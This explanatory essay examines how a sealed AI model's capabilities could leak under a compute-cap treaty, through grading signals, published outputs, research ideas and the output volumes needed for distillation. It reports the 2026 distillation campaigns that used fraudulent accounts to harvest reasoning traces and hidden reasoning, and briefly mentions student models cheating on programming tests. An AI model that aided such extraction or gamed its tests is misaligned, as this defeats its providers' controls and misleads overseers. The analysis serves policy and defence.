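A strong model can still be a poor grader. When GPT-5 graded attempts using only the record of what the agent had done, the score of Wang and colleagues' smallest student on BFCLv3 fell from 54.9 to 51.9. When GPT-5 also saw the results of the database checks, the same student's score rose to 64.5.

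### How a student improves from rankings alone

A student model that copies answers can learn only from what the teacher wrote, but one that trains against a grader or verifier produces its own answers and may find a solution the teacher never wrote. The grader only has to rate better attempts above worse ones.

Suppose a student writes repairs for a certain kind of software flaw. In 60% of attempts it merely hides the error message, in 30% it blocks the one input known to cause trouble, and in 10% it makes the program check every input, which is the proper repair. The trainer gives the grader two attempts at a time, and the grader returns only which is better. The loss for each pair is

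$$L = -(\log p_{\text{better}} - \log p_{\text{worse}})$$

Reducing this loss raises the logit of the better kind of repair and lowers the logit of the worse kind by the same amount, here 0.05. In the first 100 pairs, 46 on average contain two repairs of the same kind and have no effect. The proper repair wins all 18 of the pairs in which it meets another kind, so its logit rises by 0.9. Blocking the input gains 1.5 overall, because it beats hiding the message 36 times and loses to the proper repair only 6 times. Recalculating the student's probabilities after every 100 pairs gives these percentages:

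| Pairs ranked | Hides the message | Blocks one input | Checks every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 82 | 15 |
| 200 | 3 | 36 | 61 |
| 300 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

The grader's entire output was 300 choices between two options, which fit in 38 bytes. It never wrote a repair. A grader that chose correctly only three times in four would push the student in the same direction at half the speed. But ranking, like reinforcement learning, can't make a repair more likely if the student never writes it, so distillation beforehand could help here too.

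In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed that real models can learn from ranked pairs even when both answers are poor. In a deliberately trivial test, they used a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81.1, because the model had learned the direction of the preference instead of copying the example.

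They then took a student model with 8 billion weights, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. They trained it to prefer the answers of a model with 3 billion weights, which scored 57.5, over those of a model half that size, which scored 45.8. The student's score rose to 63.4. The same student reached 63.0 when trained instead on data built from much larger models' answers, with GPT-4o as the grader at a cost of about $10,000.

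Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple classifier, a model whose weights form a direction in space and whose accuracy depends on how closely that direction matches the ideal one, $\theta^*$. Let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the directions of a better and a worse teacher, all of length 1. Training on the preference pushes the student along their difference, and

$$(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

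where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how well each teacher matches the ideal. The push therefore has a component in the right direction however bad both teachers are. With many dimensions, the teachers' other errors usually have little to do with the student's, so moderate training improves it.

A few bits of judgement can improve a student beyond the examples it sees, which should worry a custodian. But on ordinary tasks, outsiders can get similar judgements without a sealed model. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the pairs instead of assuming that the larger model's answer was better, the student's score was slightly lower, at 62.9. A sealed grader would matter most on problems where outsiders can't tell good answers from bad ones.

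### Published outputs in other people's training data

A sealed model's outputs can also end up in a training set unintentionally. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without intentionally adding synthetic data. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek didn't need an OpenAI account to collect these answers, and OpenAI couldn't have used its query logs to trace where they went.

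The software company had good reason to publish the water utility's repair, but the repair could become training data in the same way. A crawler could later collect the explanation as ordinary text. If the company posts the problem report, the repair and a test on GitHub, it also supplies everything DeepSeek needs for one of its programming exercises. DeepSeek converted 24,667 such postings into reinforcement learning tasks and used the published tests to check the answers.

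Developers filter out some model-written pages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that the company removes generated text that adds little information, including the output of less capable models, because such text mostly repeats what is already in the training set. A sealed model's explanation of a previously unknown flaw would probably pass that filter because it is new. Scher discusses a limit on synthetic data as one possible rule, but it would have to cover pages whose origin the collector may not know.

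Nobody has measured how much capability spreads this way. DeepSeek said only that its base model may have learned something. A model probably learns very little from a few pages among trillions of tokens. A large public collection of worked repairs in one narrow field would be more useful, especially to someone looking for one.

### Whether model-written data ruins the student

If training on model-written data made models worse, these routes would matter much less. This worry goes back to a 2023 study by Shumailov and colleagues, in which each model in a series trained only on the output of the one before. Later models reflected the original data less and less accurately, an effect known as model collapse.

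Rare cases are the easiest to lose. If a fact appears in one out of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, a sample of 1,000 sentences will omit it 37% of the time. A new model trained only on a sample that omits the fact can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on the new model's output.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed this research and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment with a small language model, the error on real text rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The most alarming results depend on the assumption that developers delete all their old data after each round. Later experiments and proofs showed that the error grows without limit if new synthetic data replaces the old data, but not if the synthetic data accumulates alongside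 human data.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some kinds of model can collapse even when data accumulates and the original data stays in the mix, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still recommends a high share of real data. In a single round of training, Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from rewritten pages, but they did see the pattern that collapse theory predicts in mixtures with model-written textbooks.

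Model collapse gives a custodian little protection. Someone training a student on a sealed model's outputs needs only one round, is learning from a model more capable than their own, and can keep all their human text in the training data. They can also discard outputs that fail a check. The student may still lose rare cases, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider a real danger, and so do worse on unusual problems. Practice against a verifier is less prone to collapse because the verifier tests each of the student's attempts against a standard that stays fixed as the student changes, even though the student is learning from its own output.

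## Carrying out research results the model produces

A sealed model can help outsiders build better AI even if none of its text or scores enters a training run. Asked a research question, it can suggest a better training method, a faster program for the chips or a more informative experiment. People who understand the suggestion can then carry it out on their own machines without keeping the model's wording.

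The useful part of a research result can be short enough to remember after hearing it once. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most extra training compute into making the model larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute should go to a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this correction cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.7 at the training scale of 2023.

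### What an insight is worth under a compute cap

Suppose the old training method needs $C$ operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only $C/f$. Gundlach and colleagues call $f$ the compute-equivalent gain. If $f$ is 3, a developer who spends exactly 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, gets a model that would have taken

$$f \times 10^{24} = 3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations with the old method, three-quarters of what DeepSeek-R1 took. An inspector who counts operations would see a lawful training run. The method also helps people with few chips. The sixteen H100s that may stay undeclared would need eight months instead of two years to match an old-style run of 10^24.

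The gain can also be expressed as time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then used it to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team works, summarises the result: each year, developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. At that pace, a threefold gain is worth

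$$\frac{\log 3}{\log 6} \approx 0.61 \text{ years}$$

or a little over seven months of progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other estimates, ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, gets much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks only at how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. Some of that speed may come from training on stronger models' outputs.

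| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a threefold method is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 2 years 8 months |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 (an earlier study led by Ho) | 3 times | 12 months |
| Frontier models (Epoch AI) | 6 times | 7 months |
| All stages of training (a 2026 estimate by Ho) | 10 times | 6 months |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 (MIRI) | 16 to 60 times | 3 to 5 months |

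A method that gives a threefold improvement saves fewer months when the field is moving faster, because researchers would soon have found something just as good. Scher guesses that if a treaty made frontier AI research illegal, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, outsiders would need roughly 6 to 60 years to find what would have taken seven months at the earlier pace. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since ten times as many researchers rarely find ten times as much, but a research ban that works would still make a sealed model's suggestions more valuable.

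Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The draft treaty's cap is 100 times lower than that, a gap that sixfold yearly progress would close in about two years and seven months. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

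Some of this progress comes after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, and it attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. A better reinforcement learning method would therefore also let developers gain more capability from the further training that the draft treaty allows for existing models.

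Scher and colleagues expected algorithms to improve before a treaty took effect, and they let the parties change the thresholds afterwards. To offset a method that made training three times as efficient, the Executive Council would first have to learn that the method existed, then lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the largest permitted undeclared cluster from sixteen H100s to five.

### AI systems that have improved AI development

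Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a well-documented early case. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts. AlphaEvolve found a short scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.)

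A faster kernel usually saves time rather than operations, so it doesn't change what a developer can do with 10^24 operations. It does help someone limited to a small number of undeclared chips. Kernel speedups are also limited because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Better training methods have no such obvious limit.

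By late 2026, AI was contributing much more. METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

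Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas, and that compute then accounts for part of the progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much.

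More direct measures of AI's help vary. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite tests in which models beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but usually failed at complex debugging. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, though we can't tell from the loss alone how much AI contributed to the acceleration.

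All of these people had a model at hand all day, access to their company's code and a lot of compute. A custodian's users would have less access to all three, so the sealed model would probably speed up their research less. But people who receive a finished result don't have to repeat the work that produced it.

A leaked result could also help its recipients find the next one. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress speeds itself up, even with no growth in compute or staff, if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% and increasing. On those numbers, a leaked method makes later discoveries easier without starting a runaway process.

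### How far an idea travels without large compute

Research ideas need testing, so a compute cap might stop them from spreading. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments each original paper reported. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which is half the number that the draft treaty leaves undeclared.

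The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations to develop. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 40 minutes. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of the nine needed many chips for a short time.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but acknowledges that the papers studied leave out failed experiments and that many don't include later tests at large scale. The compute used has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for innovations that needed a significant number of operations. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028. However, researchers with little compute would use it more carefully and look for ideas they could test with less.

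Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to think that ideas transfer less well. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed. They also compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At small scale, the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so several leaked methods may help less in combination than their individual results suggest.

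But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352, and the equal-growth rule reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Together they accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends heavily on the extrapolation.

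Gundlach and colleagues infer that developers with a lot of compute benefit most from new algorithms, and that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. But how much such limits would restrict the use of a sealed model's ideas depends on how much compute those ideas need. The scale of 1.3 × 10^22 operations is just above the draft treaty's threshold for inspection and 77 times below its cap. Sixteen undeclared H100s could perform that many operations in about nine days. If a new idea brings gains at the scales where the transformer did, the treaty allows more than enough compute to use it.

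Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. An innovation saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the benefit grows steadily on a logarithmic scale between those sizes, it is about 1.8 at 10^22 and 3.1 at 10^24. Users under the cap then lose about a quarter of the benefit. Davidson writes about progress at a fixed level of compute, which resembles a capped world, and argues that scale dependence probably slows it only a little.

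The two studies also differ in that Barnett measures the resources needed to develop an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the benefit of using it. Someone who gets a proven method from a sealed model doesn't have to repeat the search that led to it or the failed experiments that Barnett couldn't count. Because Barnett's figures leave out those failures, they are too low for ordinary research but more suitable for a leak.

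This holds only if the method is already proven. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. If the sealed model can't run experiments and only one in twenty of its suggestions works, the recipients have to test about twenty to find a good one, and inspectors are more likely to notice large tests. If the custodian lets the model test its ideas on the facility's own chips, the recipients get only the ideas that passed, and most of this protection disappears.

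How well good ideas can make up for scarce compute is uncertain. Tadepalli uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour includes work by AI:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

With ten times the labour and a tenth of the compute, progress would be 1.26 times as fast. The formula behind this estimate rests on the assumption that labour can always replace compute, however little compute is left. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

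If compute is the bottleneck, some algorithms might be safe to publish. Plan A, which takes this approach, relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, objects that Anthropic's training figures suggest unmonitored compute may soon be enough, if it isn't already. As algorithms improve, inspectors also need to find smaller clusters.

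### Safety research as a permitted use

A custodian would presumably refuse a direct request for a better training method, because the draft treaty restricts capabilities research. Requests for safety research are harder to refuse, since the halt is meant to buy time for that research and a very capable model might speed it up.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published a way to train a system on people's choices between pairs of its attempts. They designed it for goals that are hard to write down, which a system might otherwise pursue in the wrong way. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

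Suppose a safety team asks the sealed model how to stop a student model from cheating on programming exercises. The sealed model suggests a quick way to find exercises whose tests the student can pass without solving the problem. Removing those exercises stops the student from learning to cheat. It also makes reinforcement learning more effective, because the student gets rewards only for real solutions. The custodian can't release the safety benefit and withhold the training improvement, because both come from the same method.

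In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to give a usable definition of capabilities work for rules that limit the compute companies spend on making AI more capable. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that does advance capabilities. Applied to a sealed model, that preference would block much useful safety research.

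They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense for limiting a company's compute, but a custodian couldn't adopt the same rule, because a single query that uses little compute might produce a very valuable training idea.

### Sorting results before release

Scher discusses having officials review research before publication, and cites two American precedents. Nuclear weapon design information is secret by default, and a 1951 law lets the government block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. Scher also warns that the later effects of research are hard to predict, and that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

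Testing a result before release may not reveal how much it would save in larger runs. A reviewer who tested Davidson's imaginary innovation in a run of 10^20 operations would measure a saving of about 9%, and might reasonably approve it. The threefold saving would appear only in a run close to the treaty's cap, and nobody could justify the cost of such a run for every result. Gundlach and colleagues say that researchers have the same difficulty recognising important ideas early.

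Reviewers would also have to be right nearly every time. If 20 of the 1,000 results they see in a year contain a valuable training idea and they catch 19, one still gets out, and they can't take it back.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an example of careful sorting. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the removed material hard to describe without giving it away. Anthropic has commercial reasons to be cautious, so the removals don't prove that the material was valuable. A custodian would have a harder job than Anthropic, which was checking one report about its own research and could get help from the people who had done it. The custodian would have to check results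 from many fields, often before anyone knew their uses.

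## How much output is needed, and what known extraction campaigns took

A better training method may fit in one sentence, but training a student model on a sealed model's answers takes many answers. The number depends heavily on what the student can already do and how much of the sealed model's ability someone wants to copy.

### Small training sets and capable students

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 examples, with surprisingly good results. They collected 59,000 questions, most of them in mathematics and science, with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, then picked 1,000 that were difficult, cleanly written and spread over many topics. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that need not be declared under the draft treaty.

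The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems). A student trained on all 59,000 examples solved 16, and one trained on 1,000 random examples solved 11. A difference of a few problems doesn't mean much on such a short exam, but careful selection seems to have made up for having far fewer examples.

A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics. The student already had most of the knowledge it needed, since it solved 84% of the easier MATH-500 problems before this training. It probably learned mainly to reason at length and check its steps before answering.

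Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this argument explicitly in *LIMO*. They raised the same Qwen model from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME with 817 examples, while 100,000 ordinary worked solutions left it at 6.5. In their view, a student whose pretraining covered a subject needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use that knowledge. (The two teams measured the same starting model on the same exam at 26.7 and 16.5, so small differences between such studies deserve little weight.)

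DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to distil R1. Its student of the same size as the *s1* student scored 72.6 on AIME, about 23 points higher, and also improved at programming and science. The larger set may explain the gap, but DeepSeek also used a different teacher and a different version of the Qwen model.

Smaller students seem to need more examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained a student with 7 billion weights on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53 on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. The examples covered only about 75,000 different questions, because the teacher answered each one 16 times. The teacher scored lower than R1 on tests, but its answers made better training material.

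For one narrow skill, Gudibande and colleagues needed just 6,000 short questions and answers about Wikipedia facts.

A custodian therefore can't set a permanent safe limit on the number of outputs. As open models improve, more of them will come close to having a given skill, and fewer examples will be enough to bring it out. A thousand examples would probably do much less for a student that lacks the underlying knowledge. A custodian can't rely on this to protect the most dangerous skills, though, because the people who choose the student can test many open models and start with the best.

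### What 200 approved users draw in a day

A modest service might have 200 users approved by the custodian, each making 100 queries a day that return 1,000 tokens apiece. It would still answer 20,000 queries and release 20 million tokens every day.

One experiment tested whether harmless questions can teach a restricted skill. Its whole training set was 9.7 million tokens, which the 200 users together draw in half a day. The table compares this with other amounts. The size of DeepSeek's set is estimated from the earlier guess of 5,000 tokens per sample, and the last row is the total from Anthropic's first public accusation that companies had distilled its models.

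| Material | Size | All 200 users | One user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *s1* training set | about 5 million tokens | 6 hours | 50 days |
| The narrow training set | 9.7 million tokens | 12 hours | 97 days |
| DeepSeek's samples from R1 | about 4 billion tokens | 200 days | 110 years |
| Anthropic's first accusation | 16 million exchanges | 800 days | 438 years |

These times are too short in one respect, because not all the users' answers will be useful to the same student. If only one answer in 20 concerns the skill that someone wants to copy, the narrow set takes ten days instead of half a day. Somebody would also have to gather the answers from many users. If the custodian withholds reasoning traces, those answers would lack the kind of text that made up most of the *s1* set.

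For the first two rows, the last column is the more worrying one, because a single dishonest user could collect the narrow training set in 97 days without exceeding the normal rate of use. A query quota, as Shevlane suggested, would slow this down. But to keep one user below 9.7 million tokens for five years, the custodian would have to limit that user to about five answers a day. Two users working together could still collect that many tokens in half the time.

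Broad copying looks much harder, but 800 days is only a little over two years, and a halt might last much longer. In ten years, this small service would release 73 million answers.

### A limit on data leaving the building

Restricting how much data can leave the facility is one of the better ideas for protecting weights. The 9.7-million-token training set is about 39 megabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. A terabyte of weights is about 26,000 times larger.

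The 200 users' daily answers come to 80 megabytes, so the custodian might cap outgoing data at 100 megabytes a day. A thief who took over the entire connection would then need 27 years to send out one terabyte. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the weights of today's leading models at several terabytes, and sending three terabytes would take 82 years. But the narrow training set would use less than half of one day's allowance.

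The custodian could lower the cap until the training set no longer fits under it. To spread those 39 megabytes over a year, it would have to release no more than about 107 kilobytes a day, or around 100 words for each of the 200 users. A cap on outgoing data is worth having against theft, but no cap can both stop capability leakage and leave the service useful.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

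The published training sets show what a small amount of output can do. The best evidence of how much output well-funded companies collect when they want a broad range of abilities comes from American developers' accusations against Chinese developers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same activity.

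MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest, with over 13 million exchanges. It targeted programming and agents' use of software tools, and its timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

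Moonshot's campaign involved over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It targeted similar abilities, as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer through its screen, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic linked the campaign to Moonshot because the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

DeepSeek made only about 150,000 exchanges, which Anthropic traced to individual researchers. Some asked for step-by-step reasoning, some for politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions, and others for the rubric-based grading already mentioned.

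A custodian should look most closely at DeepSeek's number, small as it is, because the sealed service with 200 users would handle 150,000 queries in seven and a half days. A grading query can also be worth far more than its length suggests. Anthropic also says that some of the traffic was meant to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, which the sealed service could supply within days.

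MiniMax probably obtained fewer training examples than its 13 million exchanges, because an agent may call the model dozens of times to repair one program. If a typical task took 50 exchanges, MiniMax would have collected 260,000 completed tasks, fewer than the samples DeepSeek collected from R1.

### Other campaigns in 2026

Google reported a campaign against Gemini in the same month. The campaign involved more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* (2026), and TechInformed adds that the aim was to obtain reasoning traces. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, OpenAI described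 attempts to recreate the whole process of training a model, which involves much more than collecting sample answers.

The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, it had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made from May through July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is around 850 exchanges a day per account, more than eight times as many as each user of the sealed model makes in the example.

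EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* lists Anthropic's September figures for other companies. Moonshot made more than 23 million exchanges from May through July, Zhipu (Z.AI) made more than 3.4 million in 17 days, and Xiaomi made more than 400,000 in 20 days. DeepSeek, the smallest of the three in February, made more than 12.1 million in 14 days in July.

Also in September, three American agencies published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the total extracted since late 2024 at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. For comparison, the sealed service in the example releases a billion tokens every 50 days. The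 agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Much of the advisory's attribution section lists the models each company allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted from them. For instance, according to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and Alibaba wanted software engineering and customer service dialogue.

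Some of these lists seem inconsistent with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models listed. DeepSeek updated both of its models later that year, which may explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems make the advisory weak evidence about which model learned what from which, though the campaigns may still have happened.

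The last case of that month involved the fewest requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce but don't show to users. The attempt began in early July. OpenAI says the operators worked entirely through interactions with the models, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts and notes that OpenAI has since tightened its protections.

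OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

The table shows how long the sealed service would take to answer as many queries as each campaign made.

| Campaign | Reported exchanges or requests | Main targets | Time for 200 approved users |
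|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's case, from July 2026 | 16,000 | Hidden reasoning | Under a day |
| Google's case, February 2026 | Over 100,000 | Reasoning traces | 5 days |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 7.5 days |
| Moonshot, February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, vision | 170 days |
| MiniMax, February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agents, programming | 650 days |
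| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Agents, software engineering | 21 years |

The three smallest campaigns all targeted reasoning. Sixteen thousand complete reasoning traces would be 16 times as many as the *s1* student needed, although some of the requests may have failed. A custodian that shows reasoning traces therefore gives away material that others have worked hard to get, and within days it would give away enough to train a student model.

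### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations the day after the advisory came out. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique that developers use widely. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

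The accused companies have said much less in public. Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is a common way to compress models.

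Everyone, including Anthropic and the American agencies, agrees that distillation is common. The dispute is about using false accounts, accessing models from forbidden regions and building competing products, so defending the technique in general doesn't address the specific charges.

The critics have a better point about motives. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for American export controls on AI chips. Anthropic wrote that Chinese progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, which would mean that the controls work better than they appear to. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is in a position to complain,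 but not to whether the exchanges took place.

Outsiders can't check the counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an American think tank's report that largely shares Anthropic's concern, calls them the provider's allegations and adds that using a reselling service doesn't prove a customer is distilling anything. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary work, since the American agencies say MiniMax's own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse software. Anthropic says the volume and structure of the prompts differed clearly from normal use, but only Anthropic has seen the logs.

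DeepSeek has given the most detailed account of its own training. Its researchers told the referees of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded, as the paper does, that the base model's training data included OpenAI-generated answers from the web. They also applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and its reasoning also improved greatly. The Qwen model can't have learned to reason from the outputs of reasoning models, because the public had no access to any when it was released.

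Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was one of the referees. He told *Nature*'s news service that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples, though it was impossible to be completely sure. This is good evidence about R1's reasoning in January 2025, but it has no bearing on the accusations about 2026.

### How much distillation contributed

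The American agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. This inference is weak because a large number of exchanges shows that a company thought the data was worth collecting, but is little evidence of how much its model improved.

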